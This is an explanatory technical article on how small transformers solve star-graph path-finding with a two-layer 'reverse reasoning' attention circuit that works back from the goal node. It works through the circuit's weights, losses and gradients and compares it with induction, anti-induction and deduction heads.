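# Reverse reasoning circuits in transformers: finding an intermediate node by attending back from the goal

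## The path-finding task and how attention moves information

A reverse reasoning circuit is a mechanism in a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, that finds a route by working backward from the goal. One layer fetches the goal, and the next layer finds it in a list of connections and reads off the node that leads to the goal. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes this circuit in small transformers trained to find paths in graphs. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar but longer circuit, which starts at the goal and climbs a tree one level per layer.

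Both studies belong to mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to determine which algorithm a network runs by examining its weights and activations. Path-finding suits this work because the experimenter knows the correct algorithms in advance and can build graphs on which guessing fails. It has also raised the puzzle of why a network with enough capacity for the circuit may learn it under one training objective but not another.

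### The star graph

A graph here is a set of numbered nodes joined by edges, each pointing from a source node to a target node. In a star graph, several separate paths, called arms, leave one start node, and only one reaches the goal node. The model receives the graph and the start and goal nodes, and has to write out the path between them. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed the task as a minimal example of a problem that requires looking ahead.

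A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. In this task each node number is one token. The prompt opens with the edge list, the graph written out as pairs of tokens in shuffled order, and closes with the query, which names the goal and the start. The smallest example that Huang and colleagues use has two arms and ten tokens:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
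|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 3 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Role | source | target | source | target | source | target | source | target | goal | start |

The first eight tokens give the edges 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, which form the arms 3→7→2 and 3→6→0. The goal is 0, so the correct path is 3, 6, 0. The prompt ends in 3, so the model must output 6 and then 0.

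Experimenters draw the node numbers at random for every graph and shuffle the edges, so neither a node's number nor its place in the list reveals which arm it is on. The rest of the format varies. Bachmann and Nagarajan put the start before the goal, while Huang and colleagues and Brinkmann and colleagues put the goal first, directly before the position where the model makes its first prediction. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) moves the whole query in front of the edge list.

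The first intermediate node, here 6, is the hard token to predict. Both 7 and 6 follow 3 in the edge list, and both arms are equally long, so only the far ends of the arms distinguish them. A model that uses only the start node's neighbours is right half the time, or one time in *D* on a graph with *D* arms. Once 6 is in the sequence, the model can find the next token with a single look-up, because only one edge begins with 6.

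The imbalance is clearer in graphs with longer arms. One graph from Huang and colleagues has five arms and twenty edges, with start 49, goal 18 and the path 49, 63, 31, 73, 18. Five edges leave node 49, and choosing the one to 63 depends on the whole arm. After that, each node before the goal has only one outgoing edge: 63→31, 31→73 and 73→18. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) ask their models for only the first intermediate node, because finding it makes the rest of the path trivial.

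Only the star graph concentrates the difficulty in one token. Brinkmann and colleagues use binary trees of 16 nodes, with the root as start and a leaf as goal, so the model may have to choose between branches again further down the path. The binary trees of Huang and colleagues branch at every intermediate node, so the previous node alone does not determine the next one.

### Working back from the goal

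Bachmann and Nagarajan point out two ways to solve a star graph. A solver can follow every arm outward from the start and keep the one that ends at the goal, or it can begin at the goal and repeatedly find the preceding node until it reaches the start. In the five-arm graph, the backward route runs from 18 to 73 to 31 to 63, so the solver finds the hard token in three look-ups, none of which involves a choice.

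In a star graph, several edges leave the start node, but every other node has exactly one incoming edge. The same is true of a tree whose edges point away from the root. A forward search from the start therefore has to choose between edges at least once, while a backward search from the goal never does.

This difference affects how well models learn the task. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that transformers that failed on the ordinary task could learn it, even from scratch, when the training answers listed the path from goal to start. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (Trainin, Abend and colleagues, 2026) compared left-to-right transformers with discrete diffusion models, which begin with a masked answer and can fill in its tokens in any order. On star graphs, the diffusion models filled in the path from the goal backward and, as the graphs grew,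 needed far fewer training examples than the left-to-right transformers. The gap closed when both had to write the path in reverse.

When each arm has two edges, as in the ten-token prompt, the model needs only one backward step, because the answer is the node joined directly to the goal. Xu and colleagues exclude such graphs from their measurements because simple pattern matching solves them. These graphs are still useful for identifying a circuit from the weights, but solving them is not evidence that a model can repeat the step.

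Backward search has an advantage because of the shape of these graphs. Suppose the ten-token prompt also contained an edge 5→0, with no edge leading to 5. The goal would then have two predecessors, 6 and 5, and a solver working backward would have to check which one connects to the start. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, treated the single incoming edge as a regularity that a model could exploit instead of learning general search. To remove it, they added a chain of nodes leading into the start and other nodes with up to three parents. When Trainin and colleagues tried a graph with junctions at both ends, their diffusion model no longer began at the goal. It first filled in a node in the middle of the path, where the neighbours were unambiguous, and then worked outward in both directions.

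Classical planning research has long known the same trade-off. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) says backward search is usually preferred because more actions are typically available in a given state than could have led into it. It also notes that a state may have several predecessors. *Thinking Forward and Backward* (2024) measures a problem's asymmetry by counting the steps that breadth-first search, which explores nodes in order of distance from its starting point, takes from each end. Stars and trees are extreme cases that favour backward search, so a model that works backward on them may simply have found the direction that needs fewer steps.

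### Next-token and multi-token prediction

At every position a transformer outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Next-token prediction (NTP) trains it to put high probability on the token that actually follows. For a sequence of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$, the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is in the definition of Huang and colleagues the average negative log-probability of the correct token:

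$$L_{\text{NTP}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\bigl[-\log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\bigr].$$

A token that the model predicts with certainty adds nothing to the sum. If the model splits its probability evenly among *D* candidates, the token adds log *D*, which is about 0.69 for two arms and 1.61 for five. So when a model can do the single look-ups but cannot choose an arm, only one token per path adds to the sum.

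Training normally uses teacher forcing, which means the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have produced different ones. When it learns to predict 0 in the path 3, 6, 0, its input already contains the correct 6. Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish this from autoregressive inference, in which a trained model writes an answer using its own outputs as further input. If the model chooses 7 instead of 6 during inference, the next look-up leads to 2, and the path is connected but ends at the wrong node. Teacher forcing prevents the model from encountering this consequence during training and makes it possible to learn a shortcut that uses the revealed answer.

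Multi-token prediction (MTP) asks for several following tokens at once from the same context. The version in most path-finding work comes from Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*. A shared trunk, the main body of the transformer, processes the context, and separate output heads turn the result into predictions for the next token, the one after it, and so on. (An output head has nothing to do with an attention head, which appears below.) With *k* output heads the loss is

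$$L_{\text{MTP}} = \frac{1}{kT}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\bigl[-\log P_m(x_{i+m} \mid x_1,\dots,x_i)\bigr],$$

where $P_m$ is the prediction of output head *m*. Setting *k* = 1 gives next-token prediction again, apart from a shift in the index. At position 10 of the small prompt, with *k* = 2, the first output head has the target 6 and the second has the target 0. The second must predict the end of the path before the answer has revealed the intermediate node. Teacher forcing still applies, since the context consists of correct tokens, but here that context stops at the start node.

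Gloeckle and colleagues build each output head from transformer layers and share the final conversion to token scores across heads, while Huang and colleagues use an independent linear map for each head. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) uses one linear map for all predictions and counts only the heads beyond the ordinary next-token one, so its *K* equals *k* − 1 in the formula above.

The path-finding experiments that compare NTP and MTP use the extra output heads only during training. Huang and colleagues generate answers one token at a time from the first output head, as they do for a model trained with NTP. Gloeckle and colleagues also show that the extra heads can make generation up to three times faster, but the path-finding experiments don't use them for this. If an MTP model finds better paths in these experiments, the improvement must therefore come from how training changed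 its weights.

### Attention, the causal mask and the residual stream

Each position in a transformer carries a vector, a list of numbers that at first encodes the token and its place in the sequence. In the simplified model that Huang and colleagues analyse, ten numbers mark which node the token is and ten more mark its position. Much of a transformer's computation treats each position separately, and attention is the part that moves information between positions.

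An attention head computes three vectors at every position by multiplying the position's current vector by three learned matrices. They are the query, the key and the value. To update position *i*, the head takes the dot product of the query at *i* with the key at each position *j*, which gives a score for how well the two match. The softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head averages the values with those weights:

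$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j)}{\sum_{l\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l)}, \qquad r_i = \sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j.$$

A final learned matrix maps $r_i$ into the form that the head adds to position *i*. If all ten positions of the prompt score equally, each receives a weight of 0.1 and the head averages their values equally. If one position scores 5 and the other nine score 0, that position receives about 0.94 of the weight, and the head in effect copies from it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress that queries and keys determine where the information comes from, while the value and output matrices separately determine what the head moves.

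The sums run only over positions up to *i* because the causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. Without the mask, a model could predict the next token by copying it from the input.

Under the causal mask, the 0 at position 4 in the edge 6→0 can receive information from the 6 at position 3, but the 6 cannot receive information from the 0. A complete record of the edge can therefore form only at its target node, which is where Brinkmann and colleagues found it. In the small prompt, 3→7 comes before 7→2, but 3→6 comes after 6→0, so a model that joins edges into arms within the list must handle both orders. When Frydenlund kept each arm's edges in sequence while interleaving the arms, ordinary next-token training could learn the task, so the mask accounts for part of the difficulty. Saparov and colleagues avoided the issue by training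 without a causal mask.

What a head writes does not replace the vector at a position. The network adds it on. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel between layers. As Brinkmann and colleagues set it out, layer *n* makes two additions to the vector $h_i$ at position *i*:

$$h_i^{(n)} = h_i^{(n-1)} + A_i^{(n)} + F_i^{(n)},$$

where $A$ is the output of attention and $F$ is the output of a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. The original token stays available, and later layers can read whatever earlier layers have added.

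A second attention layer can therefore do things that a first layer cannot. Elhage and colleagues showed that a transformer with a single attention layer and no feed-forward networks amounts to statistics about which tokens follow which, adjusted by individual earlier tokens. In a two-layer model, the output of a first-layer head can feed into the query, key or value of a second-layer head, which they call composition. Changing the query or key changes where the second head attends, so its target can depend on information that the first head moved from elsewhere in the sequence.

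The ten-token prompt requires two attention steps. At position 10, the first layer can form a query only from the start node, 3, and the position number. It cannot search the edge list for the goal, 0, because position 10 does not yet encode it. However, a first-layer head can copy 0 from position 9 into position 10, and a second-layer head at position 10 can then form a query that matches the 0 at position 4.

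## What the two-layer circuit computes

Huang and colleagues give a complete set of weights that carries out these two attention steps, so a reader can work through the whole computation by hand on the ten-token prompt.

### A transformer with separate blocks

The starting vector at position *t* is $x_t = (z_t; e_t)$, where $z_t$ encodes the node, or content, and $e_t$ encodes the position. Each half has ten entries and is one-hot, meaning that one entry is 1 and the rest are 0. The matrix $Z$ has the ten content vectors as its rows.

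In the residual stream of an ordinary transformer, information from different layers overlaps, so researchers have to work out which layer each part came from. Huang and colleagues instead use a disentangled transformer. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) defines this as a transformer that has no feed-forward networks, appends each layer's output to the vector rather than adding it, and replaces the separate query and key matrices with one attention matrix. The vector therefore grows from 20 numbers to 40 after layer 1 and 80 after layer 2, and the origin of each block is known.

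Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, proved that disentangled transformers are equivalent to ordinary attention-only transformers, so appending does not change what the architecture can compute. Huang and colleagues simplify the model further by setting to zero the weights that would compare a node with a position, and by fixing which block each layer and each output head reads. They chose these restrictions after looking at the weights of trained models. Nichani and colleagues saw similar sparsity on a different task, where all the weights of a trained two-layer model stayed small except those in three blocks. The equivalence proof covers the full disentangled model but not Huang and colleagues' reduced version.

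### The forward pass

Lemma 1 of Huang and colleagues writes out what the reduced model computes. Each layer $\ell$ has a content matrix $W_0^{(\ell)}$ and a position matrix $W_1^{(\ell)}$, which combine into a table of scores:

$$A^{[\ell]} = Z\,W_0^{(\ell)} Z^\top + W_1^{(\ell)}.$$

The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the sum of two numbers. One depends only on which nodes stand at *i* and *j*, the other only on the positions *i* and *j* themselves. The attention weights of the two layers are then

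$$S^{[1]} = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(\mathrm{MASK}(A^{[1]})\bigr), \qquad S^{[2]} = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(\mathrm{MASK}(S^{[1]}A^{[2]})\bigr),$$

where MASK applies the causal mask and row *i* of $S$ lists how much position *i* attends to each position.

The circuit depends on the factor $S^{[1]}$ in the second formula. Because of this factor, a position's query in layer 2 comes from whatever layer 1 fetched for that position, while the keys still come from the original tokens. Position 10 can therefore search the edge list for a node other than its own.

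With *T* for the last position, the two output heads compute

$$f_1(Z) = S^{[2]}_{T,:}\,S^{[1]} Z, \qquad f_2(Z) = S^{[1]}_{T,:}\,Z.$$

The first output head returns what layer 1 fetched for the position that layer 2 selected. This may differ from the token originally at that position. The second output head returns what layer 1 fetched for the last position, without involving layer 2.

Each of these outputs is a weighted average of one-hot vectors, so its entries are never negative and sum to one. The entries are therefore valid probabilities, and the loss takes their logarithm directly. Lemma 1 calls the outputs logits, although that term usually means scores that still need a softmax. Because the one-hot vectors represent nodes in the prompt, the model can predict only those nodes.

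### The attention pattern and the weights

Theorem 1 describes the circuit as a pattern of attention. Write *g* for the position where the goal node appears in the edge list, which is 4 in the example. The node that leads to the goal is then at *g* − 1. The theorem has two conditions:

$$S^{[1]}_{T,:} = e_{T-1}^\top \ \text{ and }\ S^{[1]}_{g,:} = e_{g-1}^\top; \qquad\qquad S^{[2]}_{T,:} = e_{g}^\top.$$

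In layer 1, the last position and the goal's position in the edge list, *g*, must each attend only to the position just before it. In layer 2, the last position must attend only to *g*. The first output head then returns the token at *g* − 1.

For any one prompt, these conditions fix only two rows of the first layer's attention, and Huang and colleagues note that the other rows are free. But the same weights must work for every prompt, and shuffling the edges can put the goal at position 2, 4, 6 or 8. A model that solves every shuffle this way must therefore attend one place back from each of those four positions and from position 10. The rows for the source nodes at positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 remain free.

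Corollary 1 supplies weights that produce the pattern, using a single number γ to control how sharply the model attends:

| Layer | Content matrix | Position matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $W_0^{(1)} = 0$ | $W_1^{(1)} = \gamma L$, where $L$ has a 1 wherever the column is one less than the row |
| 2 | $W_0^{(2)} = \gamma I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix | $-\gamma$ in row 9, column 9, and 0 elsewhere |

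Layer 1's attention scores depend only on position. Every position gives a score of γ to the position before it and 0 to every other position it can attend to, which makes this layer a previous-token head. Layer 2's scores depend almost entirely on content, with a score of γ wherever the original token equals the fetched one. Nichani and colleagues also combine a one-place shift with an identity match to build an induction head, but their second layer reads different blocks.

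The goal node occurs twice in the prompt, once in the edge list and once in the query at position 9, so a search for the goal would find both. The single negative weight in layer 2 lowers the score of position 9. The weight is in row 9 rather than row 10 because layer 1 fetches a whole vector, including its position label, so position 10 carries a label for position 9 after that layer. The weight affects only position 10, because no other position makes an attention query from a vector fetched from position 9.

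### The ten-token prompt, step by step

In the ten-token prompt, the goal is 0, the start is 3 and the correct path runs through 6. If γ is large enough for each position to attend almost entirely to one place, the circuit produces these values:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original token | 3 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
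| Token fetched by layer 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Content score from position 10 in layer 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | γ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | γ | 0 |
| Position correction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −γ | 0 |
| Total score | 0 | 0 | 0 | γ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In layer 1, every position copies the token to its left. Position 1 has nothing to its left, so it copies itself. Position 10 receives the goal, 0, from position 9. Position 4 receives 6 from position 3, so it now holds both ends of the edge 6→0.

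In layer 2, position 10's query for 0 matches positions 4 and 9. The correction cancels the match at position 9, so nearly all the attention goes to position 4. The first output head reads what layer 1 stored there and predicts 6, the hard token. The second output head reads the 0 that layer 1 brought to position 10. Together they give 6 and 0, the rest of the path.

The vector at position 10 now records the whole computation in four blocks. Their node parts are 3, from the original token at position 10; 0, which layer 1 fetched; 0, from the original token at position 4; and 6, which layer 1 had stored at position 4.

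The model would answer this prompt correctly even without the negative weight. The last edge is 3→6, so the token before the goal in the query is also 6. Without the negative weight, layer 2 would divide its attention between positions 4 and 9 and read 6 at both. If the edge 7→2 were moved to the end of the list, position 9 would have fetched 2 instead, and without the negative weight the model would split its prediction evenly between 6 and 2. The token stored at position 9 is wrong for three of the four possible last edges.

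The softmax never puts all its weight on one position while γ is finite. In layer 1, position 10 sees one score of γ and nine scores of 0, so its weight on position 9 is

$$\frac{e^{\gamma}}{e^{\gamma}+9}.$$

This is about 0.943 for γ = 5 and 0.9996 for γ = 10. These values match a general bound given in *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* (2026). If one of *n* scores exceeds each of the others by at least Δ, the other positions together receive at most (*n* − 1)e<sup>−Δ</sup> of the weight. With ten positions, the bound is 0.061 for a gap of 5 and 0.0004 for a gap of 10.

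Small errors in layer 1 carry over into layer 2 because its query is a slightly blurred copy of the goal. For this prompt, the full formulas give the token 6 a probability of about 0.91 at γ = 5 and 0.9995 at γ = 10.

### Which direction is reversed

The circuit follows the edge 6→0 in reverse, from the target node to the source node. "Reverse reasoning" does not mean that attention sweeps from the end of the sequence to its start. Position 10 attends to position 9 in layer 1 and to position 4 in layer 2, and it would attend to position 8 or position 2 if the shuffle had put the goal there. All positions perform their layer-1 step in parallel, so position 4 has fetched its 6 before any later layer reads it. Under a causal mask, every attention head attends to earlier positions or its own, whatever algorithm the model runs.

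Layer 1 also identifies the goal purely by its position in the prompt. Its content matrix is zero, so it fetches whatever token is at position 9. If that token is 2 instead of 0, position 10 attends to the 2 at position 6 and reads 7, which is correct because 2 is then the goal.

Swapping the last two tokens, so that the prompt ends in 3 and then 0, breaks the circuit if the weights stay the same. Position 10 now fetches the start node, 3. Layer 2 matches it at positions 1 and 7, where layer 1 stored 3 and 2, and the model splits its prediction between those two nodes, neither of which is the answer.

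The circuit depends on the distance between the goal and the position that has to predict the hard token. In the format that Bachmann and Nagarajan define, the prompt ends with the start and then the goal, and the answer begins by repeating the start. The hard token therefore follows the sequence start, goal, start, and looking back one place from the repeated start again lands on the goal. In Huang and colleagues' example for their larger, eight-layer model, an equals sign separates the goal from the repeated start, so looking back one place lands on the equals sign instead. A model trained on that format has to find the goal by some means other than the one-place shift of Corollary 1.

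Frydenlund describes a similar reliance on fixed positions in path-finding models more generally. The start and goal always occupy the same positions in the query and in the answer, so a model can learn to output them by position. It can then skip the last steps of a full backward search, which would check that the node it has reached is next to the start.

The two-layer circuit doesn't perform this check either. Its first prediction is the node before the goal, whatever the start node is. The start node affects this prediction only through the small amount of attention that leaks to position 10 when γ is finite. On a two-edge arm, the node before the goal is always joined to the start, so the check isn't needed.

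### One backward step

The circuit takes one step back, from the goal to its predecessor. On the five-arm graph with the path 49, 63, 31, 73, 18, the same computation would return 73, the node before the goal, but the correct first move is 63. Trainin and colleagues call a step from a node to its neighbour a first-order transition. The circuit makes only one, and longer arms require a sequence of them.

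Applying the second layer again would not produce that sequence. The goal is the last node of its arm and appears only once in the edge list, so a plain content match can find its edge. An intermediate node appears twice, as the target of one edge and the source of the next. In the ten-token prompt, a search for 7 from position 10 would match both position 2, where layer 1 stored the correct predecessor, 3, and position 5, where layer 1 stored 0, the end of an unrelated edge listed just before. A circuit that repeats the step has to favour the position where the node is a target. All targets are at even positions in this format, so extra position weights could do that, but the weights of Corollary 1 do not include them.

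A model can repeat the step in its written output or across its layers. Trainin and colleagues' diffusion models can write down each node they find and start again from it. When the researchers asked for only the first intermediate node, which removed the written steps, these models needed about as many training examples as left-to-right ones. A transformer that predicts the hard token in one pass has to do the repeated steps in its layers. Frydenlund mostly used eight layers, enough for one backward step per layer on arms of up to seven nodes, and cites a proof that the number of layers only needs to grow with the logarithm of the arm length.

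Even on the smallest graph, where a model has to predict 6 and then 0, the circuit also cannot make both predictions with the same output head. Huang and colleagues analyse the second prediction by keeping the input at ten tokens and replacing the start node at position 10 with 6. Their Corollary 2 shows that the first output head then predicts 6 again, because layer 1 fetches the token at position 9 regardless of what position 10 contains. Layer 2 therefore receives the same query, 0, finds the same match at position 4 and reads the same 6.

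In actual generation, the new token would go into an eleventh position. Extending the one-place shift to that position does not help, because the shift then fetches the start node, 3. Layer 2 finds 3 at positions 1, 7 and 10, where layer 1 stored 3, 2 and 0, so the correct answer gets only a third of the probability. The second prediction needs a forward look-up from 6 to the node that follows it, which these weights do not implement.

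### The loss of the second prediction

The failed second prediction matters for Corollary 1, which states that both the loss and its gradient shrink in proportion to $e^{-\gamma}$. The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each weight changes. Huang and colleagues define the loss of the two-layer model as

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\Bigl[\tfrac12\,(\mathcal{L}_{1a} + \mathcal{L}_{1b}) + \mathcal{L}_2\Bigr].$$

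Here $\mathcal{L}_{1a}$ is the negative log-probability that the first output head gives to 6 on the original prompt, and $\mathcal{L}_2$ is the corresponding quantity for the second output head and 0. Both approach zero as γ grows. $\mathcal{L}_{1b}$ is the first output head's loss on the altered prompt, where the target is 0 but the circuit predicts 6.

The proof of Corollary 1 bounds $\mathcal{L}_{1a}$ and $\mathcal{L}_2$ and then draws its conclusion about the whole loss. That conclusion cannot cover $\mathcal{L}_{1b}$, which by Corollary 2 equals γ plus a bounded amount. The more confident the circuit becomes, the more heavily the loss penalises its wrong second prediction. On the example prompt the values are:

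| Quantity | γ = 5 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 6 on the original prompt | 0.91 | 0.9995 |
| Probability of 0 after 6 replaces the start | 0.023 | 0.00014 |
| $\mathcal{L}_{1b}$ | 3.8 | 8.9 |
| Whole loss $\mathcal{L}$ | 0.99 | 2.2 |

When every weight is zero, each position attends equally to everything it can see, and the total loss on this prompt is about 1.75. At γ = 10, the circuit predicts the hard token almost perfectly, but its total loss is still higher than that of the zero-weight model.

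Corollary 2 also states that the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{1b}$ is exponentially small and that training therefore could not correct the error. This conflicts with the growth of the loss. Raising γ by 1 changes twenty weights by 1 each: nine in the shift, ten on the diagonal of the content matrix and the single correction. This raises $\mathcal{L}_{1b}$ by about 1, which could not happen if the gradient with respect to all twenty weights stayed close to zero.

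The proof mishandles a factor that comes from the logarithm. The gradient of a negative log-probability contains one divided by the probability of the correct token. For $\mathcal{L}_{1a}$ and $\mathcal{L}_2$, that probability approaches 1, so the factor does too. For $\mathcal{L}_{1b}$, the probability falls like $e^{-\gamma}$, so the factor grows like $e^{\gamma}$ and cancels the shrinkage in the rest of the gradient. Corollary 2 is therefore right about the prediction but wrong that the gradient vanishes. The circuit is close to stationary for the two terms it solves, but the third term still pushes the weights away from it. The proof that training reaches these weights only covers optimising $\mathcal{L}_2$ and then $\mathcal{L}_{1a}$, without $\mathcal{L}_{1b}$.

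### Why a stationary point need not be a solution

Theorem 1 calls the circuit a stationary point, which means a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero. The argument rests on how softmax responds to small changes. If *s* is the list of attention weights at a position, the effect of changing the scores is given by the matrix

$$J(s) = \mathrm{diag}(s) - s s^\top.$$

Its diagonal entries are $s_j(1-s_j)$, which is 0.25 for an attention weight of 0.5, 0.054 for 0.943, and 0.0004 for 0.9996. When *s* is exactly one-hot, the whole matrix is zero, and *Echo* (2026) shows that, for a single head, a small change in the query then has no effect on the output. Under the conditions of Theorem 1, every route from $\mathcal{L}_{1a}$ or $\mathcal{L}_2$ back to the weights passes through such a matrix. Exact one-hot attention would require infinite weights, so any finite γ only comes close to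 the stationary point.

This matrix is also zero when attention is fixed on the wrong position, because it measures how concentrated the attention is, not whether the prediction is right. The evidence that the circuit finds the hard token is therefore the forward pass, which returns 6, rather than the vanishing gradient.

Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, give a case where the gradient does vanish on an unsolved task. They use a similar two-layer disentangled transformer, whose first layer also attends by position alone. Each training sequence follows its own random rule for how the next token depends on several preceding tokens, and the model has to infer the rule from the sequence. They construct weights that make the best prediction possible from only some of those preceding tokens, and prove that the gradient at these weights approaches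 zero as the sequences and the weights grow.

The gradient vanishes there because the prediction may be too high or too low on any one sequence, but these errors average out over all the sequences that look the same to a model using only part of the context. No small adjustment to how the model uses that part lowers the average loss, even though attending to another token would.

Varre and colleagues trained models on sequences of 32 tokens, where the next token depended on the previous two. The loss stayed nearly flat for long stretches. On one of these plateaus, both first-layer heads attended to the token one place back, so the model used only one of the two tokens it needed. The loss fell again only when one head switched to the token two places back.

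## How the circuit differs from induction-style copying

The reverse reasoning circuit and the induction circuit, the best-known two-layer mechanism in transformers, both begin with a previous-token head, a common type of attention head. The induction circuit finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. In an edge list, this means going from a source node to its target, whereas the reverse reasoning circuit goes from a target to its source. The two circuits can share their whole first layer and differ only in how the second layer uses its output.

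### Induction heads and the three kinds of composition

Elhage and colleagues described induction heads in small language models in 2021. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes them as attention heads that complete sequences with a simple algorithm. If B followed A earlier and A appears again, the head predicts B. *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) traces the steps on the sequence a b c a b. A previous-token head copies the first b into position 3, which then holds both c and the information that b came before it. At the final b, an induction head in a later layer attends to position 3 because it follows a b, and copies c.

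The circuit works because the key at position 3 contains b, not c. If the keys held only the original tokens, the query for b would match the earlier b, and the head would copy b.

Elhage and colleagues also tested their induction heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the right places. Because an induction head only needs to match identical tokens, it can follow edges in a graph whose node numbers are random. In a star graph, following edges is enough for every step after the hard token.

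Composition between heads takes three forms, which Elhage and colleagues name after the vector that the earlier head's output enters:

- **Query-composition (Q-composition):** the output enters the query, so it changes what the later head searches for.
- **Key-composition (K-composition):** the output enters the keys, so it changes which positions match the search.
- **Value-composition (V-composition):** the output enters the values, so it changes what the later head copies from the position it finds.

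The same pair of heads can compose in more than one way. The notation for the two-layer circuit makes the difference visible, with $Z$ for the prompt's tokens and $S^{[1]}Z$ for the tokens that layer 1 fetched. If $W$ is a matrix that gives a high score when two tokens match, the induction circuit outputs

$$\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(\mathrm{MASK}(Z\,W\,(S^{[1]}Z)^\top)\bigr)\,Z,$$

and the reverse reasoning circuit, without its position correction, outputs

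$$\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(\mathrm{MASK}(S^{[1]}Z\,W\,Z^\top)\bigr)\,S^{[1]}Z.$$

Inside the softmax, the queries are to the left of $W$ and the keys are to the right. The factor after the softmax supplies the values. Induction therefore uses the previous-token head once, in the key, while the reverse circuit uses it twice, in the query and in the value.

With V-composition, two heads act like a single head whose attention pattern is the product of their patterns. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head, and an ablation showed that such heads had little effect in their two-layer language model. In the reverse circuit, however, the prediction of the hard token passes entirely through a virtual attention head.

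### How much induction keys depend on previous-token heads

Fittschen and colleagues measured these connections in a language model with 127 million parameters and 12 layers, trained on 100 million words of English. They fed it 16 sequences of 128 random tokens, each repeated once. For every head, they computed the average attention from a repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence. An ideal induction head scores 1 on this test, and chance is about 0.008.

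The researchers found four induction heads and two previous-token heads. One induction head, which scored 0.70, received 53% of its key through one previous-token head and 35% through the other. When the researchers zeroed both previous-token heads, that head's score fell to 0.01.

The same head's query came mainly from the first layer, with 51% through its feed-forward network and 18% through a head that attends to its own position. This is technically Q-composition too, but the earlier head supplies only the current token's identity. Identifying a reverse circuit therefore requires showing that the query carries information about a token at another position, not just that an earlier layer contributes to it.

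Fittschen and colleagues also built the circuit by hand in a randomly initialised model. Their induction heads read the current token for the query and value, and the previous token for the key. These heads scored between 0.74 and 0.81 without training, so this wiring is sufficient for induction. The percentages describe one head in one small model, and they caution that larger models may implement the same function differently.

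### Backward copying with the same first layer

The simplest way to copy backward is to keep the induction head's query and swap the roles of its key and value. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra et al., 2025) proposed such an anti-induction circuit by symmetry with induction. As in induction, the previous-token head stores each token's left neighbour at that token's position. The anti-induction head then attends to an earlier occurrence of the current token itself and copies the neighbour stored there.

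Their retrieval task asks for the character to the right or left of a query character. In the string n s 0 w 6 u p 9 v 8, with the query u, the answer is p for the right and 6 for the left. An induction head can find the character to the right, and an anti-induction head can find the one to the left.

The deduction head of Brinkmann and colleagues also copies backward, but it doesn't search for the current token. In layer 2, it searches for the goal, which layer 1 has brought to the current position. In later layers, it searches for the node that the layer before it found. The full comparison is:

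| Mechanism | Query | Key | Value | Token that comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head | Current token | Token one place back, from layer 1 | Original token | The token after an earlier copy of the current token |
| Anti-induction head | Current token | Original token | Token one place back, from layer 1 | The token before an earlier copy of the current token |
| Deduction head | Goal, from layer 1, or the node found by the preceding layer | Original token, a target node | Source node, from layer 1 | The source of the edge that ends in the node searched for |
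| Reverse reasoning circuit | Goal, one place back, from layer 1 | Original token | Token one place back, from layer 1 | The token before the goal in the edge list |

The second layer of the reverse circuit is an anti-induction head that searches for the goal instead of the current token. If the prompt ended in the goal, an anti-induction head could find the hard token in the ten-token example without Q-composition, as long as it ignored its own position.

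The deduction head has the same connections as the reverse circuit but is easier to repeat because of how the first layer attends to the goal. In the model of Brinkmann and colleagues, the first layer attends to the goal's fixed position, number 45, from every later position, so the goal remains available as the model writes out the path. In the model of Huang and colleagues, the first layer attends exactly one position back, so it no longer reaches the goal once the answer grows by a token.

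Brinkmann and colleagues also give each node two tokens, one for its role as a source and one for its role as a target. A search for node 15 as a target therefore cannot match node 15 as a source, which is the confusion that would disrupt a second backward step in the two-layer circuit. Because the two tokens differ, the deduction head cannot rely on identical tokens, and the model has to learn which source token belongs with which target token.

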